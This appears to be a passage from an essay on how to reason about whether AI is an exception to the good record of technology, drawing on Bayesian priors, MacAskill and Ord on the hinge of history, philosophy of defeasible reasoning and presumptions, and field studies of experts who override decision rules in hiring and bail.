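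Ord's objection matters a great deal for exceptions. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a value of 10 or more a probability below 1 in 10²², so anyone who uses one has more or less assumed that there are no exceptions. Suppose instead that 99 percent of cases follow that prior and 1 percent come from a more variable group with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 10 with an error of 3 then shrinks to 2.8 instead of 1. With an error of 1, it shrinks only to 9.9 instead of 5, because a fairly precise estimate that far from the average almost certainly belongs to the more variable group. Even a small allowance for exceptions therefore makes a precise, surprising result much harder to dismiss, although a very rough one still shrinks a lot.

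Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write down the right prior for charities, and preferred to rely on intuition, which he thought drew on more information than he could list. He admitted that this gives people an excuse to believe what they want. His more useful advice was to look for several unrelated lines of analysis. If nine independent estimates each give 10 with an error of 3, their average has an error of 1, which raises the adjusted figure from 1 for a single estimate to 5.

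In 2014 he turned this advice into a contrast between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking". A sequence thinker builds one model of a question, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several angles and gives the more robust ones more weight, so that one shaky line of argument can't outweigh the rest, however large the numbers it produces. Cluster thinking suits a long argument about AI in which an error at any step would ruin the conclusion. The same limit shouldn't apply to evidence whose reliability people have checked, such as a paternity test, which should outweigh the family's opinions about whom the baby looks like.

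### The hinge of history

The philosopher William MacAskill has used a very low prior to cast doubt on the reasoning behind some of the most dramatic claims about AI. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he asks how likely it is that, as Derek Parfit wrote, "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill takes this to mean that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. By "influential" he means able to do a great deal of good by spending a given amount of money or effort now. If people in later centuries will be more influential, it may be better to invest the money for them to spend.

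MacAskill sets his prior by treating each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The prior probability that someone in Scotland is among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. Similarly, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and MacAskill doesn't see why informal arguments about AI should count for much more.

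Very large ratios are not unusual, however, and MacAskill gives an example. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but people who see the cards dealt face up rightly believe what they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill calls such a claim "fishy", because there is a fairly plausible explanation of why it would seem true even if it were false. For the hinge of history, that explanation is poor reasoning. People see the importance of events around them more easily than that of distant ones, and those who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger. MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, adds that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology,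 including trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops.

His argument treats one's own judgement as the analyst who may be unreliable, so it depends on how often that judgement raises a false alarm. In the 2019 version, he guesses that people in at least 1 of every 100 ordinary centuries would have had equally convincing evidence that theirs was the decisive one. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. This is a fair way to discount an argument because he estimates the false-alarm rate from other centuries rather than inferring it from the prior. Readers can check his examples, which include the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars.

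Some of his examples are better than others. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was exaggerating, but he had noticed something real, since Qin did unify China in 221 BC and emperors ruled the country for most of the next two thousand years.

MacAskill also accepts very large shifts from his prior when the evidence is hard to get wrong. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year. That can't last, because even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He reasons that if there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around the present. Spreading that 10 percent evenly over a hundred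 centuries gives this century 0.1 percent. Getting from there to 10 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 110, which is still demanding but far less than 10 million.

Ord objected mainly to the prior, which he said largely determined the conclusion. Some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or some group fixes its values in place for good, nothing later can be the turning point, so the probability should be higher for earlier times than for later ones. Ord started from Laplace's rule, which Babbage had applied to resurrections. After 2,000 centuries of human history without such an event, the rule gives the next century a probability of about 1 in 2,000. He then counted lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the probability becomes about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on the variant of the rule that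 he prefers.

MacAskill thinks this reasoning would also justify implausible conclusions. If the same rule applied to strength, the first person ever would have to give herself a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. The answer also changes if the count starts with the first mammals or with the first computers. Ord replied that he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones. He added that MacAskill's own prior makes extinction in the next century look almost impossible before anyone has considered the evidence.

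Neither MacAskill nor Ord showed that the other's prior was unreasonable. This is mainly a problem for MacAskill, because his conclusion needs a prior close to his own. Someone who is 90 percent confident in MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million and 10 percent confident in Ord's prior of 1 in 20 has an overall prior of about 0.5 percent. The ratio needed to reach 10 percent then falls from 10 million to about 22. This comparison is rough because the two priors are for slightly different claims. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, adds that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous, and criticises both of his arguments against the hinge claim.

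Whoever is right, an optimist can't apply the figure of 1 in 100 million to the claim that AI will do more harm than good. That claim compares AI with other technologies, of which there have been thousands at most, and some have done great harm. It could also be true even if this century is not the most influential in history.

### Scrutiny that runs in one direction

People who doubt a reason because of its conclusion often then look for a mistake in it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, compares two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato who hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. One Cebes reasons that the soul is not immortal, so the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and stops listening. The other suspects the same thing, so he studies the argument more closely until he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses.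 Kelly thinks the second Cebes has a good reason to reject the argument, since the mistake would be there even if this Cebes had wanted the conclusion to be true.

The first Cebes is sometimes right. As Kelly says, Zeno's contemporaries were right to think that his proofs that nothing moves were mistaken, although they couldn't find the mistake. Probability theory explains why this can be reasonable. If a set of premises entails a conclusion, nobody can consistently give the premises a higher joint probability than the conclusion. Someone who thinks five independent premises are each 90 percent likely must give them a joint probability of about 59 percent, so he can't also give the conclusion 1 percent. He can lower his probability for the premises or raise it for the conclusion. Zeno's audience had seen things move all their lives, so they had far better grounds for believing in motion than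 for believing any premise about infinite divisions of space. An optimist's grounds for thinking that AI will turn out well are much weaker than that, so when he meets a strong argument against his view, he should expect to trust its premises somewhat less and its conclusion somewhat more.

Kelly begins with an experiment, published in 1979, in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more confident in what they already believed. Participants generally examined the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones, and many of the flaws they found were real.

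The psychologists thought this was at least partly reasonable. They wrote that people with good grounds for a belief may fairly conclude that studies that support it are better than studies that contradict it. Kelly objects that this makes a person's opinion depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. If two people heard the same cases for and against deterrence in opposite orders, each would discount the case they heard second.

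An example with two of the analysts described above can show who is right. One says that a technology is an exception, and the other says that it is ordinary. Their ratios are 9 and 1/9, which cancel out, so a listener who began at 50 percent should end there. But suppose he trusts an analyst less when her report conflicts with what he already believes, and then weighs the report by that lower trust. He then ends at 78 percent if he hears "exception" first and at 22 percent if he hears it second.

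The same error polarizes people who already have strong opinions. A listener who starts at 90 percent gives the welcome report a ratio of about 15 and the unwelcome one about 2.6. Both should count as 9, so the two reports should cancel out and leave every listener's opinion unchanged. Instead, after hearing both, he is at least 98 percent sure, while someone who starts at 10 percent falls to 2 percent or less.

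The psychologists were still right about trust. A listener who starts out 90 percent sure of the exception and calculates correctly ends up with 80 percent trust in the analyst who agreed with him and only 9 percent in the one who didn't. His belief in the exception is still 90 percent, and all three figures would be the same if the analysts had spoken in the opposite order, even though the gap in trust looks very biased. He can reasonably distrust his opponents' evidence, as long as that distrust doesn't make him surer of his own view.

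Even when the flaws people find are real, looking for them mainly in unwelcome evidence can bias their beliefs. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence takes this as confirmation and looks no further, while an opponent searches for another explanation and may well find a good one. Over the years, each collects real objections to the other side and leaves similar weaknesses on their own side undiscovered. Kelly does not think it is unreasonable to examine surprising evidence more closely, since scientists do the same with results that don't fit their theories. But people who know they do this should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it, especially those they have held for a long time.

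The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a version of the problem that is harder to correct, which he calls a "trapped prior". A man with a phobia of dogs meets a friendly Rottweiler. This should make him slightly less afraid, but his fear is so strong that he experiences the dog as terrifying and remembers another bad encounter. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Alexander suggests that political opinions can become trapped in the same way. He concedes that ordinary Bayesian updating would not produce this, since even heavily discounted evidence should move a person's belief a little in the right direction.

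Using a prior twice can leave a listener almost unmoved by strong evidence. Suppose three independent analysts, each 80 percent likely to be reliable, tell a listener with a 1 percent prior that a technology is an exception. His estimate should rise to 88 percent. If he uses his prior to lower his trust in each analyst and then applies it again to the claim itself, his estimate rises to only 1.7 percent. He may well think he is open-minded, because he listened to all three and changed his mind slightly each time.

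Therapists treat phobias with encounters mild enough that fear doesn't overwhelm the experience, perhaps starting with a picture of a puppy, and they often ask patients to predict what will happen. Some scientific journals use a similar safeguard, deciding whether a study's methods are good enough before anyone knows the results. An optimist about to read an argument that AI is an exception could decide in advance how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong, using ones about subjects on which he has no strong opinion. If he thinks they would mislead him one time in five, he should keep that figure after he sees the conclusion, so that he counts his prior only once.

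## Philosophy: presumptions, defeating reasons and the cost of mistakes

A shopper picks up a shirt that looks red, then notices that all the lamps in the shop are red. The lamps give her no reason to think the shirt is white, because a red shirt would also look red under them. But she can no longer tell much about its colour by looking at it. A label marked "white" would be a different kind of reason, because it would be direct evidence that the shirt isn't red.

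The philosopher John Pollock first described this difference around 1970. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, uses red lighting as his example of an undercutting reason, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. The label would be a rebutting reason, which is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Someone who doubts a presumption can likewise rebut it, by arguing that the general claim is false of this case, or undercut it, by arguing that the general claim is no evidence about this case.

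Undercutting reasons can also restore a belief. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a man who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that some are not. Then Simon, whom the man trusts, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. The man can go back to his old belief, although Simon has told him nothing about swans.

A single undercutting reason can weaken a presumption more than a long list of rebutting ones. Suppose an inspector at a light-bulb factory throws out most of the bad bulbs, so that only 1 percent of those in the shops are faulty, instead of 30 percent. A shopkeeper presumes that a bulb from this factory works, then hears that the inspector was ill when the factory made this batch. The probability of a fault rises from 1 percent to 30 percent, the same change as a likelihood ratio of 42 would produce. It would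 take six independent rebutting reasons, such as a rattle or a scratched cap, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, to raise the probability at least as much.

The bulb still probably works. When the shopkeeper learns that the inspector was ill, he goes back to what he would have believed about an untested bulb. If only 2 percent of untested bulbs were faulty, her illness would hardly matter.

In Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's account of why technologies turn out well, trial and repair plays the same role as the inspector. A critic who argues that nobody could repair the damage after a serious AI failure therefore undercuts the technology presumption. To show that AI will do more harm than good, she also needs some estimate of how often technologies go badly when repair is impossible, and there are few cases to estimate it from.

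Optimists can attack her undercutting reason in turn. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) imagine that Rachael calls a witness named Eric unreliable. Susan might answer that Rachael is unreliable, which undercuts what Rachael said, or that Eric is reliable, which rebuts it. An optimist who showed that AI developers do find and fix serious faults in time would be giving the second kind of answer.

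An undercutting reason should still affect the shopkeeper's estimate even if he doubts it. If he thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the inspector was ill, he should put the probability of a fault at 15.5 percent. Four independent rebutting reasons, each with a ratio of 2, would raise it only to about 14 percent.

### Whether reasons add up

Pollock also doubted that separate reasons for a belief add up at all. He gave arguments numerical strengths and proposed subtracting the strength of an opposing argument from that of the argument it opposes. If several arguments rebut the same conclusion, his rule subtracts only the strongest, so five rebutting arguments of strength 3 would reduce a presumption of strength 10 to 7, just as one would. The rule subtracts an independent undercutting reason separately, so a rebutting argument of strength 6 and an undercutting one of strength 5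 would defeat the presumption together, though neither would alone.

This seems wrong for witnesses, since two people who report that a president has been assassinated are usually more convincing than one. Pollock replied that the listener then has a single reason, the fact that two people agree, and that its strength depends on how people in that community behave. Their agreement makes the report more probable if they speak independently, but less probable if they tend to back up one another's stories only when those stories are invented.

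Much of this is compatible with multiplying likelihood ratios, which also requires people to check that their reasons are independent. But Pollock rejected the view that justification works like probability. A pollster who is 99 percent sure of each of 100 answers would be only 37 percent sure that she had recorded all of them correctly, so on that view, he argued, she could not justifiably report that 79 of the 100 people preferred one product. However, 37 percent seems a fair estimate of her chance of making no mistakes. If her errors are independent, she can be about 98 percent sure that the true figure is within three of 79, which is accurate enough for most readers of a poll.

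Reasons can cancel each other out. In an example from Nair and Horty, one symptom suggests a disease that is treated with a certain drug, and a second symptom suggests another disease that is treated with the same drug. A doctor who counted reasons would be doubly confident in prescribing it, but the two symptoms together may suggest a third disease, for which the drug is wrong. Reasons for action sometimes add up more simply. For example, a man might make an inconvenient trip to a wedding to see two aunts, but not to see only one.

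### When the more specific rule wins

If Tweety is a bird, he can presumably fly, but not if he is a penguin. Most people who hear that he is both conclude at once that he can't fly, and they would not change their minds if someone listed a thousand species of bird that can.

The philosopher John Horty treats generalisations like "birds fly" as defaults, rules that people may apply unless something defeats them. In *Reasons as Defaults*, he ranks defaults by priority, so that the higher one prevails when two conflict. The rule that penguins don't fly has priority over the rule that birds fly because penguins are a kind of bird, and information about a narrower class is usually a better guide. Nair and Horty add that priority can come from other sources, as when a meteorologist's forecast outranks a passer-by's or a colonel's order outranks a major's. People also argue about which of two reasons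 should have priority, and give further reasons for their answers.

Pollock applied the same idea to statistics. In his example, 3 percent of female drivers have an accident in a given year, so an insurer who knows only that Helen is a woman might put her chance of an accident this year at 3 percent. If the insurer also knows that she drives recklessly, and 10 percent of reckless female drivers have accidents, the insurer should use 10 percent. The 3 percent figure is still correct for female drivers as a whole, but it is no longer a reason to put Helen's chance at 3 percent. Pollock traced the principle to Hans Reichenbach, who advised using the narrowest reference class for which there are reliable statistics.

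AI hardly meets the condition about reliable statistics, because the classes most like it have few or no past members. A narrower class also matters only if its record differs from that of the wider class. If Helen drives a blue car, the insurer can ignore this unless drivers of blue cars have more or fewer accidents than other drivers.

Sometimes neither class is narrower. The review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually aren't. Neither group contains the other, so someone who knew nothing else about Nixon would need a separate reason to give one rule priority.

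Holly Elmore's two alternative labels for AI differ in this respect. Weapons are a kind of technology, so if AI were a weapon, the record of weapons would take priority over that of technology in general, as penguins do over birds. Optimists can reply that AI, like a lorry, is something people might use as a weapon, and that lorries have their own record. "Alien mind" is more like Nixon's case, because minds are not a kind of technology. The label is a reason to hesitate before relying on technology's record, but it doesn't identify which record to use instead.

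### What a presumption is for

Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought presumptions were mainly for people who have to act but can't find a decisive reason. In her 1983 formulation, quoted in *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006), people who follow a presumption "proceed as if" something were true, without having to believe it.

Courts in many countries convict most of the people they try, which suggests that a typical defendant is probably guilty, but each trial still begins from a presumption of innocence. One reason is that people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. Other legal systems have presumed guilt. In a trial by ordeal, the accused counted as guilty unless he cleared himself.

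Ullmann-Margalit thought that the choice of a presumption depends partly on which outcome is more probable and partly on which mistake would be worse. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey 2025) gives an everyday example where both considerations apply. If a friend doesn't turn up for coffee, you should presume that he forgot, not that he stayed away to humiliate you. Forgetting is much more common, and a false accusation could end the friendship.

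Weighing up every case separately takes effort, and people often do it badly. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describe rules and presumptions as ways of deciding in advance how to decide, which people adopt to reduce effort and the risk of error. In *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, Ullmann-Margalit defends a presumption by its long-run results, arguing that people who follow it should reach their goals more often than if they followed the opposite presumption or weighed the reasons afresh each time.

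How much it takes to overturn a presumption depends on why people adopted it. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* similarly ties a presumption's force to its normative foundation. If people presume that new technologies are good only because most have been, a critic has to show that AI is likely to be worse. If they also let developers go ahead because mistakes with most technologies are small enough to correct, the critic can weaken the presumption by showing that a mistake with AI would be much larger, even if no more likely.

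Governments use different presumptions for different technologies. In most countries a company can release a new mobile game without proving that it is safe, but it can't sell a new medicine until regulators have seen evidence that the medicine is safe and works. Someone can support both policies and still think medicines have done far more good than mobile games.

### Moore against exceptions, and Smart's reply

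In section 99 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that people should never break certain moral rules. Moore judged actions by their results, and he thought nobody could prove that any kind of action has the best results every time. But if following a rule is best in a large majority of cases, breaking it in any particular case is probably a mistake. To show that a case is an exception, a person would have to predict the effects of breaking the rule and judge how good they are, and Moore thought people do both badly. They are also biased, because they usually consider breaking a rule when they want something they would gain by it. Moore was sure that breaking the rule is sometimes best, but he concluded that "we can never know which those cases are", so we should never break it.

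Moore also worried that a justified exception would set a bad example. Other people would notice how it resembled ordinary wrongdoing and overlook what made it different, and the person who made the exception would find the next one easier. He even thought it right to punish someone for breaking a rule when breaking it was best.

Moore limited this advice to rules that are both useful in general and widely followed. In a society where certain kinds of theft are common, he thought it very doubtful that one person would do any good by abstaining. He also assumed that everyone could be certain the rule was useful. Elmore would deny that everyone can be certain of this for the technology presumption, so she could accept Moore's whole argument and still reject the presumption.

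In 1956 J. J. C. Smart, who also judged actions by their results, attacked philosophers who would keep a useful rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. He called this "rule worship". W. D. Ross had already described a plain exception in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), where a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break his promise if he can prevent a serious accident by doing so. If the man followed Moore's advice literally, he would keep the appointment.

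Smart accepted rules of thumb for people who have no time to think or who suspect that they are biased. His objection applies only when someone knows that a case is an exception, and Moore denied that anyone ever does. Ross's example suggests that Moore was too pessimistic. Most people who are thinking of breaking a promise may be making a mistake, but those who would break one to help at the scene of an accident are a much narrower class, and they are seldom wrong to do so. Psychologists call a case with such a rare and decisive fact a broken-leg case.

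The worry about bad examples is also weaker in some cases than in others. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick distinguished exceptions that a person would want everyone in similar circumstances to make from those he thinks right for himself but would not want others to copy. Ross's man can recommend his conduct to everyone. Someone who wants to restrict AI because its failures might be irreversible can apply the same test by asking whether she would restrict any other technology with that risk. If she wouldn't, irreversibility is probably not her real reason.

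### Counting mistakes and weighing them

A numerical example shows when Moore's advice is good. Suppose that a rule gives the right answer in 90 of every 100 cases, and a judge tries to spot the 10 exceptions. She classifies 80 percent of the exceptions and 80 percent of the ordinary cases correctly, so she spots 8 exceptions but also flags 18 ordinary cases. If she acts on every flag, she will make 20 mistakes (2 missed exceptions and 18 false alarms), compared with 10 if she always follows the rule.

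Moore is right about this judge if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. Only 8 of her 26 flags (31 percent) are correct, so a case she flags is more likely to be ordinary than an exception.

She could do better by asking a second judge who is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of hers. If they break the rule only when both flag a case, they will on average miss 3.6 exceptions and raise 3.6 false alarms in 100 cases. The total of about 7 mistakes is lower than if they always followed the rule. Moore's "never" is therefore too strong even for people with ordinary judgement, provided they can find independent confirmation.

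So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally. If a missed exception is instead ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first judge's 2 missed exceptions count as 20 and her 18 false alarms as 18, for a total of 38. Always following the rule means missing all 10 exceptions, for a total of 100. She should now act on her flags, although her judgement is no better than before and most of the flags are still wrong.

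| Cost of a missed exception, if a false alarm costs 1 | Always follow the rule | Act on every flag | Treat every case as an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 2.25 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 38 | 90 |
| 50 | 500 | 118 | 90 |

A missed exception has to be only 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm for her flags to be worth acting on. If it is more than 36 times as bad, she should stop using her judgement and treat every case as an exception, because the 2 exceptions she would otherwise miss do more harm than the extra false alarms. People do this with guns, which they handle as if loaded even after checking.

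For any single case, let F be the loss from taking a precaution that proves unnecessary, and M the precaution's net benefit if the case is an exception. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of an exception is higher than F ÷ (F + M). If F is 1 and M is 10, the threshold is about 9 percent. The precaution is therefore worth taking for a case she flags, which has a 31 percent chance of being an exception, but not for one she doesn't flag, where the chance is about 3 percent (2 of 74).

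The judge can therefore consistently deny that a case is probably an exception and still accept that we should act as if it might be. Anyone who watches her work will see more than two false alarms for every real exception and may conclude that she should stop raising alarms. To justify that conclusion, they would need to show that the false alarms do more harm than she thinks, or that she could raise fewer of them without missing more exceptions.

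Philosophers of science call a similar problem inductive risk. On this view, as Dressel (2022) describes it, science is a series of decisions that scientists make at the risk of error. A toxicologist deciding whether to declare a chemical safe should ask for more evidence if people will drink it than if they will clean drains with it. But her estimate of how likely it is to be poisonous should not change. People who think a danger more probable because it would be terrible, and then also weigh it by how terrible it would be, count the stakes twice.

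The threshold also depends on the precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that testing AI systems before release would do 1 unit of harm if AI turned out to be ordinary and 99 units of good if it turned out to be an exception. Testing is then worthwhile if the probability of an exception is above 1 percent, or above about 2 percent if the tests would do only half as much good. A long ban might do 150 units of good if AI is an exception, but 50 units of harm if it is ordinary, because medicines and other benefits would arrive late or never. The ban is better than doing nothing only if the probability of an exception is above 25 percent.

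Anyone can lower these thresholds by imagining a larger disaster, as the stranger does in Pascal's mugging, so claims about the size of the loss need evidence as much as claims about its probability. But two people who accept these figures and both give AI a 10 percent chance of being an exception should agree to the tests and reject the ban. If one of them puts the harm from the ban at only 10, her threshold for it falls to about 6 percent, and they will disagree about the ban even though they agree on how likely AI is to be an exception.

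## Experiments and field studies: what happens when people override a rule

In the last example, we assumed that the judge spotted 80 percent of the exceptions. Psychologists and economists have measured how well real clinicians, managers and judges do when they override a rule. They record what the rule recommended, what the expert did instead, and how the case turned out.

### The professor with a broken leg

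The psychologist Paul Meehl prompted much of this research with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. In statistical prediction, a formula turns facts about the prisoner into a forecast, based on how often similar prisoners reoffended. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and uses her own judgment to make the forecast.

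Meehl's best-known example is about a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A formula based on his past attendance would still give a 90 percent chance that he goes, while anyone who has seen the plaster cast would say close to zero. Meehl agreed that experts can notice facts that a formula leaves out, but he insisted on checking their record. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes his answer to the clinician who says "This one is different". Meehl wanted to know how often she had been right when she said so before. If her record was worse than the formula's, he advised people to ignore her.

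A fair test compares the clinician's overrides with the formula's predictions in the same cases. If there are only two possible outcomes, either she or the formula must be right whenever they disagree, so her overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. A formula that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right in only 40 percent of the cases where she disagrees with it, which would make her right in the other 60 percent.

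It is hard to override a rule only in the cases where it fails. Suppose a colleague predicts whether Glotz will go out on each of 200 Fridays. If she always predicts that he will, she is right 180 times. He stays at home on one Friday because he has a broken leg, and if she changes only that prediction, she is right 181 times. But if she also predicts that he will stay at home on another 20 Fridays because he looks tired, and he does so on only 4 of them, she is right 169 times.

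She is right that tiredness matters, because it raises the chance that he stays at home from 10 percent on an average Friday to 20 percent. But this should only lower her forecast that he will go from 90 percent to 80.

### Experts who see only what the rule sees

The earliest comparison Meehl found came from the Illinois parole system in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess chose 21 facts about prisoners, such as whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

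Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions, although they could answer "uncertain". When they predicted that a man would stay out of trouble, one was right 85 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, compared with 86 percent for Burgess's count. When they predicted a violation, one was right 30 percent of the time and the other 51 percent, compared with 51 percent for the count. Adding up points did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each question, and it produced a prediction for every prisoner.

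Later comparisons have mostly had the same result, with experts often matching a formula but seldom beating it. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 of them. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46 percent, the two methods were about equal in 48 percent, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. In a second collection of 48 comparisons, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), the figures were 52, 38 and 10 percent.

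These comparisons are between an expert and a formula, but someone who claims an exception usually knows what the general rule implies and has decided to set it aside. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discussed two experiments on overriding a rule in this way in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989).

In the first, Lewis Goldberg looked for a way to tell from a personality questionnaire whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic. His best rule added the scores on three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted the scores on two others. It was right for 70 percent of new patients. Twenty-nine judges, some novices and others experienced psychologists, were right for 62 percent on average. Some judges later saw the rule's answer for each patient and knew how accurate the rule was. They generally improved a little, but every one would have done better by always following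 the rule.

The second experiment, by Leli and Filskov, was about diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. After seeing the formula's results, inexperienced clinicians got 68 percent right and experienced clinicians got 75 percent right.

The experienced clinicians saw the formula's answer and still made 8 more mistakes per 100 patients than it did. Each correct override removes one of the formula's mistakes and each incorrect one adds a mistake. So even without a count of the overrides, we know the incorrect ones must have outnumbered the correct ones by 8 per 100 patients. If the clinicians overrode the formula for 20 patients in every 100, for example, they were right about 6 and wrong about 14.

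Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians identify too many exceptions. They thought clinicians who overrode a formula less often might do better than the formula alone, but said nobody had tested this properly.

One possible cause is that a description of a particular person can push the general figure out of mind. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told one group that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another that it described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches, such as one of a man who disliked politics and enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and estimated how likely each man was to be an engineer. The first group's estimates averaged about 55 percent and the second's about 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, the first group's odds should have been about 5.4 times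 the second's, so if 50 percent was right for the second group, the first should have said 84 percent. People used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when they read one that fitted both professions equally well, they ignored the proportions and said 50 percent.

An important limit of the experiments on clinicians is that Goldberg's judges saw only the questionnaire scores that the rule used. They had no other facts that could justify an exception, so they could only weigh the scores differently, and formulas are good at weighing facts. Outside the laboratory, people who claim an exception usually say that they know something the rule leaves out.

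### Managers and judges who know more

Hiring managers meet applicants, so they can learn things a test does not measure. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms recruiting for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Their data, in the 2017 revision, cover 127 locations and about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after the firms introduced an online test. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

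The firms especially wanted people who would stay. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks of that were paid training. Using the test to hire increased the time people stayed by about 25 percent.

Managers still often went against the color ratings. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22 percent of the possible exceptions.

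Nobody recorded the managers' reasons, so the economists could not check them. They reasoned that managers who go against the test more often should end up with better workers if they do so only when they know something it missed, and with worse workers if they are mistaken or prefer applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

Managers who overrode the hiring test more often ended up with worse hires. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average also lost more than half of the improvement from the test.

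Some managers may have made exceptions because their green applicants were weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Managers also do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher output. In the data on output per hour, which cover about a quarter of the workers, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

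The main weakness in the data is that they don't show who turned down an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had refused would seem to have overridden the test. The result held when the economists looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The jobs were also simple, and Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' judgement to be more useful in complex work. They cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals pick up valuable information that is missing from CVs and other numerical measures.

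*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each person who overrode a rule with the rule itself, whereas the hiring study compares managers with each other. It covers 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw a risk score, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the score left out, such as a full description of the charges. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant failing to appear in court or getting arrested again before the case ended. Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

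A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she is just as good at predicting which defendants will commit it. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

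She had kept some of those 83 people in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so every judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases showed how such people behave when free. Angelova and colleagues used those cases to estimate the missing figures.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 still gives the 90 and 10 percent figures.

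The bail study is stronger evidence than the experiments on clinicians, because the judges had additional facts and most of them still lost accuracy by overriding the rule. But it also shows that the kind of expert Meehl described, who beats the formula, exists. Banning all overrides would have improved most judges' decisions and made the best judges' decisions worse.

### What the better overrides had in common

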